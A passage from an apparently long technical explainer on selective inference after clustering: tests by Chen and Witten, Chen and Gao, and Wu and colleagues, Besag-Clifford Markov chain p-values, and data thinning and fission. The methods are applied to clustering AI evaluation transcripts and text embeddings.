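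Chen and Witten's test holds fixed the cluster assignments at every step of k-means, so its p-value depends on the starting points. Neufeld and colleagues found that a related test, which also fixes every step, was "surprisingly sensitive to the random seed" that starts the algorithm. An evaluator should choose the seed before seeing any p-value, because trying seeds until one gives a small p-value is another form of selection. Many programs also run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the tightest clusters. Chen and Witten's test does not account for that choice because it is designed for a single run.

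### Single features and several clusters

A test on the overall distance between two failure clusters does not show which features differ, such as length, the number of tool calls or how often the model apologizes. Chen and Gao (2023) adapted the method to test a single feature in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*. They shift the clusters along one feature, and correlated features move in proportion to the correlation. The gap in a single feature can be positive or negative, so the p-value comes from a truncated normal distribution rather than a truncated chi distribution.

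In Chen and Gao's simulation, 150 observations formed two true groups that differed only in the first and last of ten correlated features. K-means mixed up the groups enough that its clusters also differed in the other features. For those features, the naive test gave p-values that were far too small, while the selective p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Hivert and colleagues had proposed a similar test, but it assumed that the features were independent and approximated the p-value by simulation. Chen and Gao's test computes the p-value exactly, but it requires knowing how strongly the features vary and correlate.

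Neufeld and colleagues tried this test on real cells. In 1,999 cells of two types, the naive test flagged 800 of 1,000 genes at the 0.01 threshold, and the selective test flagged 686, of which 633 were also among the 800. In 1,000 cells of a single type, the selective p-values were reasonably close to evenly spread, even though the data were clearly not normal. However, slight changes in how they assembled the single-type data made the test perform much worse. They also had to give up the preprocessing that works best before k-means on such data, because the test requires the clustering to run on the same numbers it tests.

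With 16 clusters there are 120 pairs, and an evaluator may want one answer about all of them. The simplest valid approach is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest selective p-value by the number of pairs. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (Yun and He, 2024) confirms that this correction controls the error rate, but it becomes more conservative as the number of clusters grows. The paper's alternative is a single test of whether all the chosen centres are equal. The test measures the centres' spread around their average, moves them all towards or away from that average together, and records when k-means no longer makes the same sequence of cluster assignments.

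One advantage of the joint test is that its result does not depend on how the evaluator lists the pairs. Comparing the first cluster with each of the other 15 tests the same hypothesis as comparing all 120 pairs, namely that all 16 centres are equal. The joint test therefore gives the same p-value for both lists, whereas the Bonferroni correction multiplies p-values by 15 for the first list and by 120 for the second. However, a rejection shows only that at least two centres differ, not which ones. Yun and He also handle certain cases in which the analyst chose the pairs after seeing the clusters, for example by picking the two closest, by conditioning on that choice as well.

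### Adding chance to the clustering

In the tests so far, the truncation set has a hard edge. At a gap just above it the algorithm returns the same clusters, and just below it the algorithm never does. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, soften the edge by making the algorithm itself slightly random. Ordinary hierarchical clustering always merges the closest pair of clusters. Theirs draws a pair at random, with

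probability of a merge proportional to exp(−distance/τ),

where τ is a small fraction, typically 0.1, of the average distance among all the pairs available at that step. If three pairs are at distances 1, 2 and 3, then τ is 0.2 and the algorithm picks the closest pair 99.3% of the time. If the distances are 1, 1.1 and 3.9, τ is again 0.2, but the closest pair wins only 62% of the time and the second closest takes nearly all the rest. Chance therefore plays a part mainly where the data hardly favour one merge over another.

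To compute a p-value, Wu and colleagues again vary the separation of the two clusters and leave the rest of the data's structure unchanged. They weight each possible separation by the probability that the random algorithm would have made the same merges. The formula above gives these probabilities directly, so the analyst doesn't have to work out a truncation set and can use any linkage. The test statistic is the ratio of the spread between the two clusters to the spread within them, so the analyst doesn't need to know the noise variance.

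In simulations with 30 observations in two groups, this test had more power than two earlier selective tests under all four linkages tested, except for small effects under single linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest members. The clusters were about as good as the ordinary algorithm's when τ was at most 0.1 times the average distance, but clearly worse at 0.25 times. The results are also harder to reproduce, because two analysts with the same transcripts may get different clusters and so test different hypotheses. The evaluator must commit to one random draw before looking at the p-values.

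The null hypothesis is also stricter than that of Gao and colleagues. It states that every observation in the two clusters has the same true values, whereas theirs states only that the two averages agree. This may be a sensible starting point for 100 replies to one request. But if the replies are to 100 different requests, the hypothesis is almost certainly false before any clustering, since each request has its own typical reply, and we would learn little about the two clusters by rejecting it. An appendix to the study gives a version for known variance that follows Gao and colleagues more closely.

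Wu and colleagues also use their p-values to choose the number of clusters. Their procedure works up the tree from the bottom, divides a total allowed error rate of 5% among the merges, and stops at the first merge that a test rejects. In 2,000 data sets of pure noise, it found more than one cluster less than 1% of the time, compared with 60.8% when it used naive p-values. The error guarantee covers only finding too many clusters, so the procedure can still find too few. Given measurements of penguins from three species, it most often found two clusters.

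### What the conditioning costs

Selective tests lose power because they cannot reuse the information used to choose the clusters. Neufeld and colleagues divide the information in a data set into the part that determines the choice of clusters, the part that the extra conditions remove, and the part that remains for the test. When the clusters are obvious, the condition rules out very little, and the selective p-value is close to the naive one. Hardly any information remains for the test when small changes in the noise would have produced other clusters, so the test is weakest for the borderline clusters that evaluators have most reason to test.

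A large selective p-value is weak evidence that two clusters are the same. Gao and colleagues, for example, clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length and tested all six pairs among four of the clusters. One pair came from a single species, and its selective p-value was suitably large at 0.59. Two pairs from different species had p-values of 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less. But the other three pairs, which also came from different species and looked clearly separate in a plot, had p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. One of these three had the largest gap of all six pairs, but that gap lay close to the lower edge of the truncation set. This can happen even to distant clusters, because moving two clusters closer together or farther apart also changes their distances to all the others.

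Published power figures also need careful reading. In their main simulations, Chen and Witten report power only for data sets where the tested clusters match true groups exactly. They report a measure without this restriction in an appendix. With three groups of 50 observations, ten features, and true centres two or three standard deviations apart, k-means never recovered the groups exactly, so the restricted measure could not be calculated. Evaluators usually don't know whether their clusters match true groups, so they can't tell whether the main power figures apply to their clusters.

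The loss is even easier to see in confidence intervals. *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves that an interval built from a truncated normal distribution has infinite expected width if the truncation set is bounded on at least one side. If the set extends to infinity in both directions, the width is finite and is at most the ordinary width plus the width of the gap in the middle of the set.

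Selecting the best of several candidates, each measured with a standard deviation of 1, shows how an interval's average width can be infinite. The winner's measurement must exceed the runner-up's, so the runner-up's measurement is the lower end of the truncation set. If the winner leads by 0.1, the 95% selective interval reaches about 37 units below the runner-up, whereas an ordinary interval extends about 2 units either side of the measurement. If the lead is 0.01, the selective interval reaches about 370 units below. Leads ten times smaller are about a tenth as common but make the interval ten times wider, so the average width is infinite. Most individual intervals can still be short. Kivaranovic and Leeb show that in the extreme tail, the width that 1% of intervals exceed is roughly ten times the width that 10% exceed.

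Extra conditioning makes the problem of wide intervals worse. Kivaranovic and Leeb's main example is the lasso, a regression method that selects a subset of variables. Intervals that condition on both the selected variables and the signs of their coefficients are easier to compute, but their expected width is always infinite. Intervals that condition only on the variables sometimes have finite expected width. Neufeld and colleagues overstate the result by applying it to all such intervals. The theorem can apply to intervals based on Chen and Gao's truncated normal, but it does not cover the chi distribution that Gao and colleagues use for the overall gap. The lesson about borderline choices still applies to that test, as the penguin example shows.

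### Conditional and unconditional guarantees

Statisticians disagree about whether a conditional guarantee is worth this drawback. A conditional guarantee, such as control of the selective type I error, holds separately for each result that the selection could produce, while an unconditional guarantee holds only on average over all of them. Any method that meets the conditional standard also meets the unconditional one, because an error rate of 5% for every possible selection gives 5% overall. The reverse is not true, since a method can have a 5% error rate overall but a higher rate after some selections and a lower rate after others.

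Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation. One candidate has a true value of 4, all the others have a true value of 0, and the analyst reports a 90% interval for whichever has the highest measurement. The intervals are Bonferroni intervals, wide enough that the chance of even one candidate's interval missing its true value is at most 10%. Over 2,000 data sets, the winner's interval contained the true value 98.3% of the time, well above the target. When the right candidate won, it did so practically always. When a wrong candidate won, which the figures imply happened in about 9% of the data sets, it did so only 81.1% of the time. (Ordinary 90% intervals never contained the true value in those cases.)

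They conclude that selective inference should aim for conditional guarantees. In their example, a government tries several programmes and adopts the one with the best result. If it picked the wrong programme, the unconditional interval is also more likely to mislead it about how well that programme works, so that "we are wrong twice." Similarly, if a developer repairs the failure mode with the highest measured rate and that mode came first by luck, the developer has chosen badly and the interval is also more likely to overstate the mode's failure rate.

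The argument for the weaker goal, an unconditional guarantee, is mainly about power, and Neufeld and colleagues accept that it has force. They write that conditional guarantees can be so demanding that they "virtually eliminate all power", in which case an unconditional guarantee may be more realistic. Unconditional methods that correct for every possible choice also don't require the analyst to describe how the choice was made, and they remain valid after any amount of informal exploration.

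The two-feature example shows how much this can matter. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 transcripts into two groups. If we apply the Bonferroni correction to the naive test for all of them, a gap between two clusters of 50 is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations, however the analyst found the clusters. If the transcripts come from two true groups whose centres are three standard deviations apart, this crude test will detect a difference almost every time. The selective test will do so only about six times in ten, by a rough calculation based on the transcript nearest the dividing line. The crude test compares less well when there are more than two clusters, because it must correct for more possible pairs, and in embeddings with thousands of features, where it requires a far larger gap.

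The choice between a conditional and an unconditional test depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is only that a set of transcripts is not one homogeneous group, an unconditional test is enough and may have more power. If a report names a particular cluster and a developer will act on it, the relevant error rate is the one among repetitions that would have produced that same cluster, and only a conditional test is guaranteed to limit it.

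## Selective tests on text embeddings

Most of the selective tests described so far require the covariance of the noise, which describes how much each feature varies by chance and how strongly the features vary together. For text embeddings, this covariance is unknown, and the evaluator has to estimate it, usually from the same transcripts being clustered. Even a small embedding model returns 384 correlated numbers per text, which gives a covariance with 73,920 distinct entries. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, show that the two obvious estimates fail in opposite directions and give a test that needs neither.

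### Two estimates that fail

The within-cluster estimate measures how far transcripts lie from the centre of their own cluster. K-means forms clusters that make this spread small. In the example of 100 replies from one group, the cut at zero reduced the standard deviation from 1 to 0.60, so this estimate would put the noise variance at 0.36 instead of 1. Chen and Gao simulated a single normal group, clustered it, and used the within-cluster estimate in Chen and Witten's test for k-means. The test rejected 16.1% of true null hypotheses at the 5% threshold.

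The overall sample covariance measures how far transcripts lie from the average of the whole data set. Using it protects against false rejections, but the noise estimate then includes the distance between real groups. If two equal groups have centres 5 standard deviations apart, the overall variance along the line between them is 1 + 2.5² = 7.25 times the noise variance. In Chen and Gao's simulation with two true groups at a separation of 5, the test rejected for only 18% of the pairs of clusters from different groups when it used this estimate, compared with 78% when it used the true covariance.

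*Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (González-Delgado, Deronzier and colleagues, 2023) showed that a test using an estimate that is too large still controls the error rate in large samples. Chen and Gao point out that this guarantee requires the estimate to come from data independent of the clustered sample. But if the separate transcripts used for this estimate contain the same groups, the estimate is still too large and the test still has low power.

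Avoiding the problem by assuming that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable is also risky. When Chen and Gao gave every pair of features a correlation of 0.5, a k-means test based on that assumption rejected 17% of true null hypotheses in the median setting and 69% in the worst.

### A test that does not need the covariance

An ordinary t-test does not require a known noise level, because multiplying every measurement by ten also multiplies the difference in means and its standard error by ten, leaving t unchanged. Chen and Gao's test extends this idea to many correlated features, then corrects for the clustering.

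Suppose the two tested clusters contain r transcripts in total, each with q features. We subtract the joint average of the r transcripts from each of them, which leaves a table D of deviations with r rows and q columns. The polar decomposition splits this table into two factors:

D = Q × H.

H is a q × q matrix whose square is r − 1 times the sample covariance of the r transcripts, so it contains the scale and correlation of the features. Q describes how the transcripts are arranged after removing scale and correlation, and its columns are orthonormal. If all r transcripts share the same true value and the noise is normal, Q is independent of H and every possible Q is equally likely, whatever the covariance. The unknown covariance therefore affects only H, which the test holds fixed.

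To measure how far apart the clusters are, the test uses Hotelling's statistic, the version of the squared t-statistic for several features:

T² = (n_A n_B / r) × dᵀ S⁻¹ d.

Here n_A and n_B are the cluster sizes, d is the gap between the centres, and S is the within-cluster covariance. A gap increases T² more in directions where the transcripts within each cluster vary little. S is too small after clustering, for the reason given above, but this does not invalidate the test, because it compares T² only with values from other data sets that the algorithm clustered in the same way.

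T² depends on Q alone, through a number u between 0 and 1:

T² = (r − 2) × u / (1 − u).

With one feature, u is the share of the total variation that lies between the two clusters. In the example of 100 replies, u is 2/π, or about 0.64, so T² is about 172, the square of the t-statistic of 13. For two groups fixed in advance, u would average about 0.01. But when k-means splits pure noise into two clusters, u is always near 0.64, give or take about 0.03, so the observed value is not surprising.

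The selective p-value is the following ratio, in which "share" means share of all possible Q:

p = (share that returns A and B with T² at least as large as observed) / (share that returns A and B).

Each Q corresponds to a hypothetical data set in which the transcripts in A and B move relative to one another, while their joint average and covariance stay the same and all other transcripts stay fixed. In the earlier tests, the two clusters move along a line without changing shape.

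### Walking through the possible data sets

No formula gives this ratio. With 75 texts and 20 features, Q has 1,270 free coordinates, and drawing it at random almost never returns the same two clusters. Chen and Gao therefore take a random walk, known as a Markov chain, starting from the real data. At each step, they rotate Q by a random angle, convert the result back into a data set, and rerun the clustering. They keep the step only if the algorithm returns A and B again.

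Counting how often T² on the walk exceeds the observed value does not give a valid p-value, because the walk moves slowly and stays too close to its starting point. In one setting, a test based on this count rejected 18.5% of true null hypotheses at the 5% threshold.

Besag and Clifford published a remedy in 1989. The computer chooses a random position on a path of, say, 5,001 data sets, places the real data there, and walks both forwards and backwards until the path is full. Every step is as likely as its reverse, so if the null hypothesis is true, each data set on the finished path is equally likely to be the real one. The real data's rank by T² is then equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5,001, and the p-value is that rank divided by 5,001, with ties broken at random. This p-value is exact for a path of any length. A slow walk reduces only the test's power. If the walk never moved,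 the p-value would be a random number between 0 and 1, which is valid but has no power.

In the simulation above, the new test rejected 5.7% of 900 true null hypotheses. At a separation of 5, it rejected the null hypothesis for 99% of the pairs from different groups, compared with 78% for Chen and Witten's test with the true covariance. The older test has less power because it also holds every intermediate step of k-means fixed, which leaves less information for the test. Chen and Gao also offer a faster version of the new test that lets only T² vary and holds the rest of Q fixed, which reduces power for the same reason.

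The main version reruns the clustering 10,000 times per p-value, which took two to five seconds with 200 observations and k-means. However, a path of 5,001 data sets limits how small a p-value can be. Sun and colleagues' sixteen clusters form 120 pairs, so after a Bonferroni correction each pair would need a p-value below about 0.0004 to be significant. The real data would then have to rank roughly first or second on the path. An evaluator with that many pairs should choose a longer path before starting.

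### The drug-review experiment

One of the three real data sets in Chen and Gao's paper consists of text. They took 3,000 patient reviews from Drugs.com, each at least 20 words long and labelled with the condition the drug was for. They used a standard embedding model, bge-small-en-v1.5, to turn each review into 384 numbers, then reduced these to 20 with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of features along which the data vary most. They computed the components from reviews outside the data set they tested.

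For data with known groups, they drew 100 reviews each of drugs for birth control, depression and acne, and ran k-means with three clusters. The clusters largely matched the conditions. One was 93% depression reviews, another was 91% birth control and the third was 98% acne. For data without obvious groups, they drew 75 reviews of birth-control drugs with ratings of 4 or less out of 10. K-means with two clusters split these into groups of 41 and 34 reviews.

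| Pair of clusters | Sizes | Naive test | New selective test | Faster version | Older k-means test, overall covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| depression and birth control | 107, 106 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶ | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| depression and acne | 107, 87 | below 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| birth control and acne | 106, 87 | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁷ | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| two halves of the negative birth-control reviews | 41, 34 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

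The naive test gave overwhelming evidence in all four rows. The new test rejected the null hypothesis for the three pairs with different conditions but not for the split of the negative reviews. The older test with the overall covariance did not reject it in any row, even though any reader could tell the acne reviews from the depression reviews.

This is encouraging evidence that the method can work on embeddings, but the groups were easy to tell apart. Reviews of acne drugs and of antidepressants differ in topic, as do failed mazes and failed crosswords in the clusters of Sun and colleagues. An evaluator usually wants to know whether two clusters on the same topic record different ways of failing, and only the last row comes close to testing this. A p-value of 0.14 from 75 reviews does not show that the complaints are all of one kind. Some patients may have complained of weight gain and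 others of low mood, and the test may have missed the difference. The data set is also a quarter the size of the other one, so sample size may explain part of the difference between the p-values. Running the test on many sets of 75 reviews that share a condition and a low rating would have shown how often it rejects the null hypothesis in such cases.

Like the earlier tests on the overall gap, this test does not show which features differ, and the components of an embedding have no names. The evaluator still has to read the transcripts to find out what separates the clusters.

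### What the null hypothesis means for transcripts

The new test uses the same strict null hypothesis as Wu and colleagues, that every transcript in both clusters has the same true value. Without this assumption, differences among the true values within a cluster would mix with the noise in D. Chen and Gao say that testing only whether the two averages are equal, without knowing the covariance, remains an open problem.

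Taken literally, this hypothesis is false for replies to different requests. But the evaluator can instead treat the requests as a random sample and assume that the embeddings of their replies follow a single normal distribution. The variation between requests then becomes part of the unknown covariance, and the mathematics does not change. The null hypothesis is now that the transcripts in A and B come from the same normal distribution, and an evaluator can learn something by rejecting it.

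What the evaluator learns depends on the shape of the cloud as well as on any gaps in it. A rough calculation with one feature and 100 transcripts shows the difficulty:

| How the 100 values are distributed | Typical u after k-means splits them in two |
|---|---|
| one normal group | 0.64 |
| two equal normal groups, 2 standard deviations apart | 0.68 |
| evenly spread over a range, with no gap | 0.75 |
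| two equal normal groups, 3 standard deviations apart | 0.75 |

In the first row, u varies by chance by only about 0.03, so the test would usually reject when values are spread evenly over a range, as they could be if testers repeat a request anywhere from once to forty times. It would give much the same result for two groups 3 standard deviations apart, so a rejection cannot by itself support claim 2, that the clusters are separate. The test would also usually miss two real groups that are only 2 standard deviations apart.

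### Checking the other assumptions

The assumption that transcripts are independent is the most likely to fail, because red-teamers reword the same prompt many times and benchmarks run the same task repeatedly. González-Delgado and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets of pure noise with correlated observations, divided each into three clusters, and applied Gao and colleagues' test as though the observations were independent. The p-values were too small, and the error grew as the number of features rose from 5 to 50.

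Their correction extends most directly to data in which every pair of observations is equally correlated, but transcripts come in families, with strong correlation within a family and little between families. The correction also requires the evaluator to know either the correlation between observations or the covariance of the features, since the method can estimate only one of the two. The evaluator cannot safely remove the correlation before clustering, because González-Delgado and colleagues show that this can change the clusters, and the test then concerns a different hypothesis. The simplest precaution is to keep one transcript per family.

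Embeddings are not exactly normally distributed, and many models scale every embedding to length 1, which rules out normality. Chen and Gao tested how much this matters, using 200 observations with no real groups. After k-means clustering, the test kept its error rate when the data had heavy tails (more extreme values than a normal distribution) and when the features were principal components. It rejected at most 7.1% of true null hypotheses when they replaced the lowest 5% of values in each feature with zeros. After average-linkage hierarchical clustering, it rejected at most 7.4% with the zeros, but too many with heavy tails.

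This check drew its heavy-tailed data from a multivariate t distribution, in which each observation has its own random amount of spread. Transcripts may well behave like this, since refusals resemble one another more closely than compliant answers do. This is a reason to prefer k-means to average linkage when using the test. TF-IDF features are a more serious problem. A short failure description contains only a few of the vocabulary's thousands of words and phrases, so nearly all of its features are zero, compared with only 5% in the simulation. An evaluator using TF-IDF features should at least reduce them to principal components before clustering and testing.

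The two tested clusters must together contain at least q + 2 transcripts, where q is the number of features. That is 386 transcripts for 384 features and 3,074 for the 3,072 features used in *UpBench*. The two largest clusters of Sun and colleagues have only 187 descriptions between them, so the test can't use the raw embeddings. With 20 components, even their two smallest clusters, which have 43 descriptions together, would be enough, but power drops when the number of features is close to the number of transcripts. Ten components may therefore be better. Chen and Gao reduced their leukaemia data to ten components, and the test separated clusters of 24 and 15 patients with a p-value of 0.005. The evaluator should fix the number of components before seeing any p-value.

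The clustering must give the same result every time it runs on the same data. K-means does this if the evaluator fixes its starting points. The evaluator must also either choose the pair of clusters to test in advance or test every pair. The published version of the test does not account for the further selection involved in picking the two clusters that look most different. In principle, the evaluator could add an explicit rule for picking the pair to the walk, which would then keep a step only if the rule picked the same pair again.

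### Which pipelines the test can cover

Chen and Gao's proof does not depend on the clustering algorithm. It requires only that a computer can rerun every step from the feature table to the final clusters thousands of times on simulated tables. This requirement gives a practical way to sort the steps of a transcript pipeline.

Steps before the embedding do not cause this problem. If a judge model writes the failure descriptions, the test treats them as the data. The judge may still distort those data, but the walk does not need to run the judge again. Naming the finished clusters does not cause the problem either, because a name does not change which transcripts belong together.

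The test cannot account for merging done by a language model, because the model decides by reading transcripts or descriptions, and the data sets on the walk are tables of numbers with no text. An evaluator can test the clusters that the algorithm returned before the merging, but the resulting p-values do not apply to the merged failure modes. For the same reason, the test cannot be used with tools in which a judge model does the sorting itself, such as the one from Transluce.

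Choosing the number of clusters by eye causes a similar problem, because a person cannot look at 10,000 plots and choose again each time. A program could apply a written rule at every step of the walk. It could use Sun and colleagues' rule about puzzle families, since each description keeps its puzzle label when its features change. But each step would then involve clustering with 2, 3, 4 and more clusters until the rule was satisfied, which would take much more computing time than fixing the number in advance.

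The walk can use UMAP followed by HDBSCAN, the combination in *OmicsBench*, if the evaluator fixes the random seed. The two together act as the clustering algorithm, and the evaluator should test the components that go into UMAP rather than its output. UMAP places each transcript according to its neighbours, so the five numbers it returns for one transcript depend on all the other transcripts, which violates the test's independence assumption. If one run of UMAP and HDBSCAN takes five seconds, a single p-value takes about 14 hours.

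The test may also have low power, because the walk keeps a step only when both clusters return with exactly the same members, and HDBSCAN can drop a borderline transcript after a tiny change. The walk may then hardly move, and the p-value will be valid but nearly random. Chen and Gao got good results with Leiden clustering, which links each item to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely linked groups. With 100 simulated observations, the error rate was 4.3% with two features and 5.1% with five, and the test rejected for 99% of pairs of true groups at a separation of 4. They did not try UMAP or HDBSCAN.

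One way to avoid UMAP is to compress the embeddings with a neural network trained on other transcripts and then frozen. Mizui and colleagues developed a selective test for k-means on the output of such a network. The network must be piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each one. Varying the gap in one input feature moves the data along a line that crosses only finitely many regions. Within each region, the k-means conditions are quadratic inequalities, as in Chen and Witten's test, so a computer can find every stretch of the line on which the algorithm returns the same clusters. The embedding model itself cannot be the network, because its input is text rather than normally distributed numbers. The method also requires that the covariance of the input features is known and that the network was not trained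 on the tested data.

In one application, Mizui and colleagues trained a network on 8,237 immune cells of a single type and clustered 1,500 others into three groups. For the three pairs of clusters, the naive test flagged 507, 426 and 717 of 1,000 genes at the 5% threshold, while the selective test flagged 34, 99 and 78. If no gene differed and every assumption held, the selective test would typically flag about 50 genes per pair, so the counts of 99 and 78 may reflect either real variation among the cells or a poor fit to the assumptions.

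Many evaluators also remove outliers or drop features before they cluster, and these steps use the data too. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (Miyata, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that accounts for a whole sequence of such steps. The analyst must fix every setting in advance, including the number of clusters, and the paper leaves choosing settings from the data to future work. The test covers k-means and DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN that treats two points as neighbours if they lie within a fixed distance. For DBSCAN, it finds the gaps at which no pair of points starts or stops being neighbours, which for 700 transcripts would mean checking 244,650 pairs. This method does not apply to HDBSCAN, which has no fixed distance.

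One of their experiments shows why it matters how such tests are reported. They ran two pipelines on immune cells of a single type and tested the same six genes after each, using 400 other cells to estimate the covariance. All the naive p-values were 0.000. After the DBSCAN pipeline, the selective test found differences in two genes, MT-CO2 and JUN. After the k-means pipeline, it found differences in two others, S100A4 and LTB, and the p-values for MT-CO2 and JUN were above 0.95. Both sets of results may be correct, since the pipelines formed different clusters and so tested different hypotheses. But an evaluator who ran both and reported only the more convincing one would be making a further selection that neither p-value accounts for.

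## Splitting the data between clustering and testing

Selective tests use the same transcripts twice and correct for the reuse. An evaluator can instead avoid the reuse by forming the clusters from one part of the data and testing them on an independent part. Any ordinary test is then valid, even if the evaluator chose the clusters by eye or let a language model merge them. But the second part must both be independent and describe the transcripts in the clusters, and most ways of splitting the data fail at least one of these requirements.

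### Holding out half of the transcripts

Splitting the data does not make the test valid if the evaluator clusters half of the transcripts, assigns each of the others to the nearest cluster, and compares features in the second half only. The assignment uses the same features as the comparison.

Take again the 100 replies to one request, with lengths scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If k-means clusters 50 of them, it cuts them near zero. Assigning the other 50 to the nearer cluster puts those above zero in one group and those below zero in the other. The two averages are again about 0.80 and −0.80, so

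t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/25 + 1/25)) ≈ 9.

The naive test on all 100 replies gave 13. The value is lower now only because the test has half as many replies.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem in 2,000 data sets of pure noise with two features. They clustered a training set, then gave each test observation the most common cluster label among its three closest training observations (a 3-nearest-neighbour rule). The ordinary test, applied to the test set alone, still gave p-values that were far too small. Neufeld and colleagues explain that any method of assigning held-out observations to clusters must use the held-out data, a point they say still causes confusion in the scientific literature.

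The comparison does answer a different question. Bi and colleagues distinguish the average of the particular items in a cluster from the average of all items that a fixed rule would put there, and the comparison tests the second. If the rule is "longer than average", new replies that satisfy it will be longer than new replies that do not. But dividing any cloud of points with a line also gives two groups with different averages, so the result is no evidence for the clusters.

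Splitting can also make small clusters harder to find. Sun and colleagues' smallest cluster has 19 descriptions, so a random half would contain nine or ten of them, and the algorithm might miss the group. Holding out transcripts works better when the tested quantity isn't used to assign transcripts to clusters. The verdict is one such quantity if the assignment rule uses only the text of the prompt.

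### Data thinning

Data thinning divides the numbers that describe each transcript instead of dividing the set of transcripts. Every transcript then appears in both parts and keeps its cluster label. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) set out the general method. For a feature Y that follows a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², the evaluator picks a fraction ε between 0 and 1, draws random noise, and computes

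Y_sel = εY + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ²,

Y_inf = Y − Y_sel.

The evaluator clusters on Y_sel and tests on Y_inf. The two parts add up to Y and have means εμ and (1 − ε)μ, so both carry information about μ. They are also independent. The chance variation in Y shifts both parts in the same direction, the added noise shifts them in opposite directions, and with this amount of noise the two effects cancel exactly.

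Thinning makes the clusters worse, because it multiplies the distance between two groups by ε but the standard deviation within each group by √ε. When ε is one half, groups 3 standard deviations apart in the full data are only about 2.1 apart in Y_sel. A larger ε gives better clusters but a weaker test. Two evaluators who thin the same transcripts can also get different clusters, because they draw different noise.

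Thinning also works for several other distributions. If a feature is a Poisson-distributed count, such as the number of apologies in a transcript, the evaluator can toss a coin for each apology to decide which part it goes to. An evaluator can also thin the number of failures in nine runs of a task by splitting the runs at random into two groups. But nobody can thin a single pass-or-fail verdict. For parts that add up to the original, this is because the sum of two independent quantities that both vary takes at least three values, and a verdict has only two.

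Thinning splits a transcript's embedding but leaves its text whole. If a person or a language model reads the transcripts to merge or adjust the clusters, the clustering uses information from the test part, and the split no longer keeps the test data independent of the clusters.

### What happens when the assumed variance is wrong

The cancellation requires the true variance. If the true variance is σ² and the evaluator assumes s², the covariance between the two parts is

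Cov(εY + noise, (1 − ε)Y − noise) = ε(1 − ε)σ² − ε(1 − ε)s² = ε(1 − ε)(σ² − s²).

If the assumed variance s² is too small, the covariance is positive. Replies that are long by chance in the clustering part then tend to be long in the test part too, so the false gap between the clusters carries over. If s² is too large, the covariance is negative and the false gap reverses, so the "long" cluster is shorter on average in the test part. A two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction, gives false findings in both cases. A one-sided test that requires the gap to keep its direction gives them only when s² is too small.

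Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, derived the false positive rate when k-means splits a single normal group in two. For ε = 1/2 and a two-sided t-test at the 5% threshold, their formula gives:

| Assumed variance ÷ true variance | False gap in the test part | False positives with 100 replies | False positives with 1,000 replies |
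|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | same direction | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | same direction | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | same direction | 14% | 80% |
| 1 | none | 5% | 5% |
| 1.25 | reversed | 14% | 80% |
| 2 | reversed | 79% | nearly 100% |

The first row is the variance an evaluator would estimate within the two k-means clusters of the 100 replies. More data makes the problem worse, because the covariance stays the same while the test becomes more sensitive.

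Hivert and colleagues argue that this makes thinning circular in practice. The evaluator needs the variance within each true group, but can estimate it only after finding the groups, and the test is supposed to establish whether they exist. The evaluator can compute the overall variance without knowing the groups, but it is too large when the groups are real. In the earlier example of two groups 5 standard deviations apart, using it would give the two parts a correlation of −0.76 within each group. Power also falls, because the two parts become uncorrelated across the whole data set, so the test part loses much of the group structure that the clustering found. The evaluator also cannot thin the data into three parts and estimate the variance from one of them, because even the first split requires the variance.

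With several features, the formula holds for whole covariance matrices. An evaluator who thins each feature separately implicitly assumes that the features are uncorrelated, and any real correlation between them makes the two parts dependent. For example, Hivert and colleagues took 454 bone-marrow cells of a single type and thinned the counts of 500 genes one gene at a time. They formed two clusters from one part and used the other part to compare each gene between the clusters. The test rejected the null hypothesis for every gene. When they clustered and tested each gene by itself, so that correlations between genes could not matter, the test rejected it for 5% of genes.

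Whether all 500 rejections are false depends on what counts as noise. Genes may vary together because the cells really differ, for instance in how active they are. The clusters could then differ in their true averages even without separate cell types. The coordinates of a text embedding are also correlated, so an evaluator should never thin them one at a time.

Neufeld and colleagues got milder results on the 1,000 immune cells of a single type described earlier. Two versions of thinning gave p-values that were more evenly spread than the naive ones but still too small. On the cells of two types, the two versions flagged 714 and 693 of the 1,000 genes, while the selective test flagged 686. The extra genes may reflect higher power or false findings, and Neufeld and colleagues say they cannot tell which from the data.

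### Why no better split exists for a single observation

Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* that if one observation has several normally distributed features and nothing is known about their covariance, no method can divide the observation into independent parts that both carry information about the unknown mean or covariance.

Several observations can be split together. If two independent replies have the same covariance, their sum and difference are independent, whatever that covariance is. Dharamshi and colleagues extend this idea to any number of observations, but each new row of data then mixes several of the original rows. Chen and Gao point out that a transcript clustered in one part therefore has no counterpart to test in the other.

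The alternative is to split the data into dependent parts and account for the dependence in the test. The evaluator adds noise with any convenient covariance, clusters on the first part, and tests the second part using its distribution given the first. This is now the usual meaning of data fission, though *Data fission* (2021), which introduced the term, also covers independent parts. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that, for normal data, the independent version is the same as thinning up to scale. In *Discussion of "Data fission"*, Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024) interpret the dependent version as a remedy for thinning with the wrong distribution.

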